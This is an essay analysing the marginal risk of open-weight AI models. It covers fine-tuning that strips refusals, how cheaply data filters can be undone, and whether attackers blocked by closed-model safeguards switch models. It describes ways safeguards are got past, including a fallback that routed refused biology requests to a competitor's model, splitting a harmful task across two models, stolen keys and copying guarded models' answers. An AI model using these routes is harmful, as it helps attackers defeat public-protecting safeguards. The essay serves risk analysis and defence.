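The comparison with other open-weight models has an obvious weakness. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but tested its rivals without doing the same to them, and so underestimated the worst that people could do with those rivals. This matters less than it seems to for the conclusion about marginal risk, because the error makes gpt-oss look worse:

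measured lead = tuned gpt-oss − rival as published

true lead = tuned gpt-oss − tuned rival

Suppose, with invented scores, that the fine-tuned gpt-oss gets 50 points and a rival model gets 46 as published, so gpt-oss has a measured lead of four points. If fine-tuning would add five points to the rival's score, gpt-oss would be one point behind when both were tuned. As long as competent tuning doesn't lower the rival's score, gpt-oss's lead over the tuned rival can't be larger than the measured one.

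OpenAI did not measure how dangerous the open-weight models already available could become after fine-tuning for harm. If DeepSeek-R1 gained as much from fine-tuning as gpt-oss did, attackers already had a better tool than its published scores suggested. In that case, if releasing gpt-oss added little risk, this was partly because the existing risk was already high.

Even with this error in its favour, the conclusion about marginal risk has limits. gpt-oss clearly beat its rivals on TroubleshootingBench even before the harmful training. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological ability. They also note that a model could add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune, which test scores don't measure. DeepSeek-R1 has more than five times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss gave similar ability to people with less hardware. OpenAI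 compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so the study has no direct evidence on whether gpt-oss was ahead of other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep could take open-weight models to High or beyond. They thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

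### METR's review

The evaluation group METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and published its account in October 2025. METR saw an early draft that described OpenAI's use of the technique on o4-mini, along with details of the training data and records of the tests. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

Several of the outside reviewers' recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, because a fine-tuned gpt-oss that beat the experts on that test might have reached OpenAI's High capability threshold. An earlier version of the test had inflated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. It also added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data, reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, and described the attacker it assumed.

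OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table shows eight, probably because METR considers one of the nine only partly addressed. That recommendation was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement, and later said that it has preset internal thresholds for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model is from High.

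OpenAI accepted only suggestions from METR that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which would give a poorer attacker the benefit of training they couldn't afford. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft for this reason and changed none of its conclusions.

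### Why the result does not cover the models of 2026

OpenAI's argument from o3 doesn't work for a model that beats o3 before any harmful training. Several open-weight models have since passed o3 in general ability, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may have passed it in virology too. A developer would need other evidence to show that such a model is below High.

The hacking results of zero are also out of date, now that AISI has found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on its newer cyber ranges.

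Even the finding that extra training barely helps with hacking may not hold for newer models. gpt-oss failed mostly because it handled long tasks badly, so specialised practice could do little for it. Newer models handle long tasks much better, so a lack of specialised skill may account for more of their remaining failures, and practice could then help more. It could also help less if their developers have already included most of the useful training, and only new experiments can show which is true.

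OpenAI hoped that other developers would use its study as a guide. Moonshot has published a related experiment that compares versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without security data. The experiment measures how much ability Moonshot held back, but not how much an attacker could add to the published weights. CAISI and AISI didn't measure this either when they tested GLM-5.2, so their results are better read as a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could do.

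### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning for harm would be less worrying if the published model had never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI tried to keep such material out of gpt-oss's training data by reusing its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful documents, especially on dangerous biology. It also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets roughly in half.

To test whether reducing the biology data had worked, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction and did about as well on general tests. Both models had further training to remove their refusals. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, though a successful reduction should have made it do worse. This suggests the filter had little effect, but Wallace and colleagues point out that it might also mean attackers can't gain much by training gpt-oss on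 the missing texts. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in other ways. Half of a large dataset may also still contain most of the facts in it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment, training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch with the same design but different training data. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed them to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

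The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right without any knowledge of biology, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

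The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of training, while earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning matters too, because companies often adapt open-weight models to their own work. Training on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the rival protection in the study, which disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text.

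Filtering doesn't help if someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a summary of the relevant research paper, it answered questions about that paper well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when they fine-tuned the model and then supplied the paper with their questions. A model with a web browser can find such papers itself, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse for biology tasks. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information directly gains less from a model that looks it up. That is true of plain facts, but a beginner may still need help to understand a research paper.

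### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand rounds of training costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100. One fine-tuning run took them nearly ten hours on one advanced chip, at about $5 an hour. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of texts and the skill to use it.

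The models in that experiment were small, and the cost of fine-tuning rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for that model, about 400 times as many as the small model. If fine-tuning the small model costs $50, fine-tuning the larger one on the same amount of text would cost something like $20,000. The actual cost may be lower, because the Kimi K3 design uses only some of its parameters for each token, or higher, because a larger model may need more text. Even ten times as much text would cost about $200,000, well within the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

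Specialised biological models are a harder case because developers usually publish their weights and the models are small enough to retrain with little computing power. The usual protection has been to leave data on viruses out of training. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering worked as intended, and worked better in larger models. The unfiltered models got much better with size at predicting how a mutation affects a viral protein, while the filtered ones made only 36% of that gain. Both improved equally on other proteins.

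Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, though, and filtering made almost no difference in some other families. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79, using less than half a percent of the computing that had gone into training it. Smaller models cost less to restore.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar weaknesses in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers trained it without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on some of the missing viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, it predicted the sequences of a held-back species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Excluding one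 species therefore protects little if data on its close relatives is available.

Predictions for more distant relatives were much harder to improve. For one family of viruses, a longer run improved the predictions for a held-back group by about 20%, but they were still worse than those for harmless sequences. For another family, 40 times as many rounds as in the quick test produced no significant improvement. So a broad filter can still give some protection, as long as attackers can't get data on the excluded group. But that data is available for most known viruses, since biologists share sequences in public databases.

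Wei and colleagues also found that filtering had left some of the knowledge in Evo 2. Without fine-tuning the model, they fitted a simple formula to its internal values, and the formula predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. One reason for caution about all of these results is that the abilities are still weak. Fine-tuning raised the match between Evo 2's own predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That nearly closed the gap with unfiltered models, which means the unfiltered models also predict poorly.

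### Moonshot's reduction of hacking data

Filtering is less promising when the danger comes from a skill rather than from facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As that training grew, Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of the company's announcement, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

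Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own unpublished test. The model gets a program's source code, a short hint and a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

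| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The version with the security data solved 57 percentage points more than Kimi K3. Removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. This doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, though an attacker who can keep trying may care little about that. The rest of the gain probably comes mostly from better programming and more persistence on long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for them.

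Moonshot's test may also be easier than others. Kimi K3 couldn't use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run code of its choice in the joint test by the British and American institutes, but it did so in a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test. Developers rarely publish comparisons like the one between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is still useful because both versions took the same test.

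Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Despite the word "absolute", this is a marginal standard, because it compares the release with the strongest models anywhere. It would allow a very dangerous open-weight model as long as a closed one was more dangerous. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, which fits AISI's finding that it is about level with a model from June. But some of the strongest closed models are available only with safeguards, so an open-weight model can be less capable than they are and still give attackers capabilities they couldn't get before.

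By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro was slightly behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, on this test, but would have been ahead with the security data. The company may also have been cautious because, a week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on some tools for finding flaws.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't cover tampering, such as downloading the weights and training them on the kind of security data Moonshot left out. Moonshot reached 90.5% by including that data from the start, so an attacker with similar training methods might reach about the same level. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI gained almost nothing from training gpt-oss on 264 puzzles. But gpt-oss was a weaker model, and Moonshot's result suggests that security data helps a stronger one.

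## Whether a blocked attacker would switch to an open-weight model

Worst-case fine-tuning helps estimate how much harm an attacker could do with an open-weight model, but not how many people refused by a closed model would switch to one. Some won't know that a suitable model exists, some will fail to set it up, and others will give up or try a different closed model. If enough of them don't switch, the closed model's safeguards can prevent harm even when the open-weight model is equally capable.

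### When only some attackers switch

The earlier formula for the redundancy argument assumed that every attacker uses the best single model available. A slightly longer formula drops that assumption. Let *q*(c) be an attacker's chance of success with the closed model, *q*(o) the chance with the open-weight model, and *q*(0) the chance with neither. The safeguard blocks a share *s* of attempts. A share *t* of the blocked attackers switch to the open-weight model, and the rest carry on without AI. Without the safeguard, the chance of success is *q*(c). With it, the chance is:

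(1 − *s*)·*q*(c) + *s*·[*t*·*q*(o) + (1 − *t*)·*q*(0)]

Subtracting this from *q*(c) gives the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of success:

reduction = *s*·[*q*(c) − *t*·*q*(o) − (1 − *t*)·*q*(0)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the closed model and 1% with no model, and that the safeguard blocks 90% of attempts. The table shows how many percentage points the safeguard takes off the attacker's chance of success when the open-weight model is weaker than the closed model and when it is equally capable.

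| Blocked attackers who switch | Open-weight model gives a 3% chance | Open-weight model gives a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Half | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| None | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

A closed model's safeguard is useless only if an open-weight model is equally capable and every blocked attacker switches to it. If half of them switch to an equally capable model, the safeguard still prevents as much harm as it would if all of them switched to a model half as useful. Anyone who calls safeguards redundant therefore has to show that blocked attackers would switch, as well as that a comparable model is freely available.

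The average *t* can hide a large difference between attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 casual attackers and 10 determined ones try to use the closed model, and the safeguard blocks 90% of each group. A fifth of the blocked casual attackers switch to an open-weight model, while all of the blocked determined ones do.

| | Casual attackers | Determined attackers |
|---|---|---|
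| Number | 90 | 10 |
| Chance with closed model / open-weight model / neither | 2% / 1% / 0% | 20% / 18% / 10% |
| Expected successes without the safeguard | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected successes with the safeguard | 0.34 | 1.82 |

The safeguard prevents 81% of the casual attackers' successes but only 9% of the determined attackers'. Only 28% of all the blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model, but they include all of the determined attackers, who are the more dangerous group.

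A safeguard can also achieve little because the closed model itself adds little. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and found that low-skilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. For those offenders, *q*(c) is close to *q*(0), so it hardly matters whether they switch. The study came out in March 2026 and excludes states and organised crime groups, so it doesn't cover the attackers who could gain most from the latest models.

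The share of attempts blocked also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes two researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so by design it let most of this work through. For work like this, *s* is close to zero and there is little need to switch.

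### Whether attackers know about the open-weight model

According to GovAI, if a rival's model is equally capable, a company can lower its misuse safeguards without raising total risk only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival's model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using the two models together must give them no extra benefit. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

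Attackers may not know which model would help them most. GovAI suggests that they might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they have never heard of. If the famous model then loses its safeguards, they get help they would not have found elsewhere.

Attackers probably don't stay unaware of the best open-weight models for long. Developers advertise their models' scores, and government institutes publish comparisons that name the strongest open-weight model for cyberattack. A model's ability in biology is harder for an outsider to judge, because fewer evaluators publish results and beginners have trouble spotting a model's mistakes, as they did in the laboratory trial.

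Customers don't always know when they have switched models, either. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

### What it takes to switch

Running the largest open-weight models privately takes a lot of hardware. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters are compressed to half a byte each, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips at $5 an hour each would cost about $90 an hour, and the real number of chips would be higher because the model also needs memory while it runs. A government or a successful ransomware gang can afford that. A lone attacker might be able to afford a few hours, but would also have to know how to make the chips work together.

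Smaller models run on much cheaper machines but are less capable. In Hughes and colleagues' study, offline open models appear to be slower and lower in quality, and to need a lot of computing power. Most offenders in the study used mainstream products, and the researchers found encouraging evidence that these products' guardrails have real effects. If switching took no money or effort and the alternatives were equally good, the guardrails should have had much less effect.

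An attacker doesn't need to own any hardware, because many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. A whole simulated attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro costs only about $42. An attacker also doesn't have to remove a model's refusals if someone else has already uploaded a version without them.

Hosted access costs less than running a private copy but is less private. A hosting company can keep records, filter requests and close accounts, much as a closed developer can. It may not bother, and an attacker refused by one host can try another. But an attacker who wants to be certain that nobody is monitoring their requests has to pay for a private copy.

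An attacker who switches to a hosted open-weight model may still be using the closed one. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. One of these customers was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably linked to the Chinese military. People who left Claude for Moonshot's own service could therefore have encountered Claude's safeguards again, which couldn't happen to someone running a private copy of Kimi.

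One technically skilled person can also switch models on behalf of many others. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. The scientists didn't have to know about the other model or set it up, so for them *t* was close to 1. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm.

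### What known offenders did

Closed developers have documented a few cases where a user hit a safeguard and continued. The first case below comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and the others from Anthropic.

| User | What the safeguard stopped | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Planning a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Apparently ran the campaign without ChatGPT; method unknown |
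| Developer of the platform for life scientists | Dangerous biology requests | Sent them to a competitor's more permissive model |
| Researcher working on bird flu | High-risk work on Anthropic's stronger models | Used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Z.ai staff copying American models' hacking ability | Getting useful hacking answers from Claude Fable | Turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model |

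All four carried on, but neither company reports that any of them switched to an open-weight model. Two clearly moved to other closed models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor's model in the life-science case, so it could be open or closed. The formula should therefore allow for the best alternative of any kind, not just open-weight models. If a blocked attacker can get the same help from another closed model, the first developer's safeguard achieves less than the formula suggests.

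The bird flu case is the best evidence that a safeguard can reduce help even when the user persists. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that the two weak models gave limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. By May 2026, when Anthropic discovered the case, open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 in general ability and were probably stronger than the models the researcher was using. The researcher may not have known this, may have found Claude more convenient, or may also have used an open-weight model, which Anthropic could not have seen.

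In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT refused to help with the plan in mid-October 2025. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described local teams experimenting with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The staff may have used these models instead of ChatGPT for the planning, or they may have written the plan themselves. The campaign's videos got single-digit view counts and its most-viewed picture on one site got 108 views, but OpenAI can't tell whether the campaign would have done better with ChatGPT's help.

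Many criminals go to a lot of trouble to use closed models when they could download an open-weight one for free. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen Claude keys, the codes that customers' software uses to reach the model. A group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automatically open new accounts and exploit free trials to get anonymous access to premium models. Google also found that Xanthorox, a service that criminals sell as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones.

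This suggests that attackers don't regard open-weight models as perfect substitutes, but it doesn't show how many blocked attackers would switch. A stolen key gives its user free computing power and makes the activity look like a real customer's, and neither advantage depends on the model being better. The thieves were also mostly getting the help they wanted. They might prefer Claude while it helps them and download an open-weight model as soon as it stops.

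The evidence also comes mainly from companies that can see only their own customers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, but it has no comparable record of people who never used Claude or who left for good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid AI companies' monitoring. Investigators who find an attack often can't tell which model was used. When Google Threat Intelligence Group caught criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, it was highly confident that they had used AI and thought the model wasn't Gemini, but didn't identify the model.

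Nobody can reliably estimate *t* without better evidence. That evidence would have to come from outside the closed developers, for example from computers seized by police or interviews with convicted offenders.

A blocked request can also alert the developer, a benefit of safeguards that the formula leaves out. One blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of scientists, and Anthropic passed its findings to other AI companies and to governments. Banning the operator achieved less, since the operator was back within days. Attackers who move to a private copy of an open-weight model escape this kind of detection, and strict safeguards may drive the most careful attackers to do so.

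### Using two models together

A blocked attacker can also keep using the closed model for some steps and use an open-weight model for the rest. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with the models of the time. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The attacker can give the first to a closed model with safeguards and the second to a weak model that rarely refuses. In one test, the task was to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

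The closed model never produced anything harmful in this test, so its safeguards didn't fail. Two other open-weight models could do about a quarter of the tasks alone, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised one of them to 50% but the other only to 31%. GPT-4 judged the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges.

GovAI cites this study as a reason to doubt that a company can safely lower its safeguards, because two unrestricted models may do more harm together than either could alone. The study also supports a less welcome conclusion, which is that guarding the closed model doesn't prevent the combination. Let *q*(u) be the chance of success with both models unrestricted, and *q*(p) the chance with the open-weight model plus whatever help the guarded closed model still permits. If every blocked attacker switches:

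reduction = *s*·[*q*(u) − *q*(p)]

In the first invented example, the safeguard lowered success by 1.8 points when everyone switched to the weaker open-weight model. If permitted help from the closed model raises the switchers' chance from 3% to 4%, the reduction falls to 0.9 points. If using both models without restrictions would also give a 6% chance instead of 5%, the reduction returns to 1.8 points. Jones and colleagues measured how much permitted help can add to a weak model, but not what the two models could do together if neither refused, so their results don't establish whether combining models makes safeguards more or less valuable.

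Attackers already divide work between models. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) reports that attackers OpenAI caught typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine automated phishing that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. Anthropic describes a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to help build software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on a private network.

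The clearest example is a surveillance system that a consultant used Claude to design and build for Mali's state intelligence service. It can monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but it couldn't switch off the finished system because that runs on local models in Mali. The local models didn't have to be as good as Claude at engineering, because Claude had already done that work.

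### Accidents and loss of control

The switching formula applies only to deliberate misuse. The number of accidents depends instead on how many people use each model and how often it harms them:

expected accidents = users of model 1 × its accident rate + users of model 2 × its accident rate + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed chatbot has 10 million users and that its safeguards cut serious accidents from ten to one per million users a year. Removing the safeguards would raise the yearly total from 10 to 100. An open-weight chatbot without safeguards and with a million users might cause another ten accidents, but it would not reduce the 90 that the closed company would add.

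If overly strict filters drove half a million users from the closed chatbot to the unguarded one, there would be about 4.5 more accidents a year in total. A company that wants to reduce accidents has a reason to avoid filters that annoy people without protecting them, but it has no reason to drop useful filters just because a rival is careless.

Loss of control doesn't follow the formula either, because each model that might escape raises the total risk. GovAI adds that harm from AI reshaping institutions and markets may also grow with each risky model deployed.

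### How closed models change the baseline

The formula treats the open-weight model's ability as fixed, whatever closed developers do. But some open-weight developers train on closed models' answers, so releasing a stronger closed model may also make the next open-weight model stronger. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of those answers are about either subject.

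Comparing a closed model's risk with that of open-weight models is partly circular when the open-weight models were improved by copying the closed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying a closed model raises an attacker's chance of success with an open-weight model from 2% to 3%. The closed developer later removes its own safeguards and argues that this adds little risk, since attackers already have a 3% chance without its model. But a third of that chance came from its model. The copying also makes people who use only open-weight models more dangerous, and the developer's calculation of its marginal risk doesn't count them.

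Safeguards may slow this down, as The Decoder suggested in the case of Kimi K3. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because the safeguards made Fable's answers less useful. In the invented example with a weaker open-weight model and full switching, suppose safeguards also lower the chance that the open-weight model gives an attacker from 3% to 2.5%. The reduction then rises from 1.8 to 2.25 percentage points, and attackers who never tried the closed model also become less dangerous.

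But Z.ai's staff then chose other American models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker, and GLM-5.3 still became the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack that CAISI had tested. Safeguarding one model therefore does little to hold back open-weight models if developers can copy another that is nearly as strong. Blocking openly dangerous answers isn't enough either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that even the answers a guarded model permits can pass on some harmful ability to a model trained on them.

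Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of copying Claude, and it can't see how much of their models' ability came from that copying. Moonshot's own comparison suggests that most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking came from further training by Moonshot itself. If closed developers prevented all copying of their models, open-weight models would probably still improve, but more slowly.
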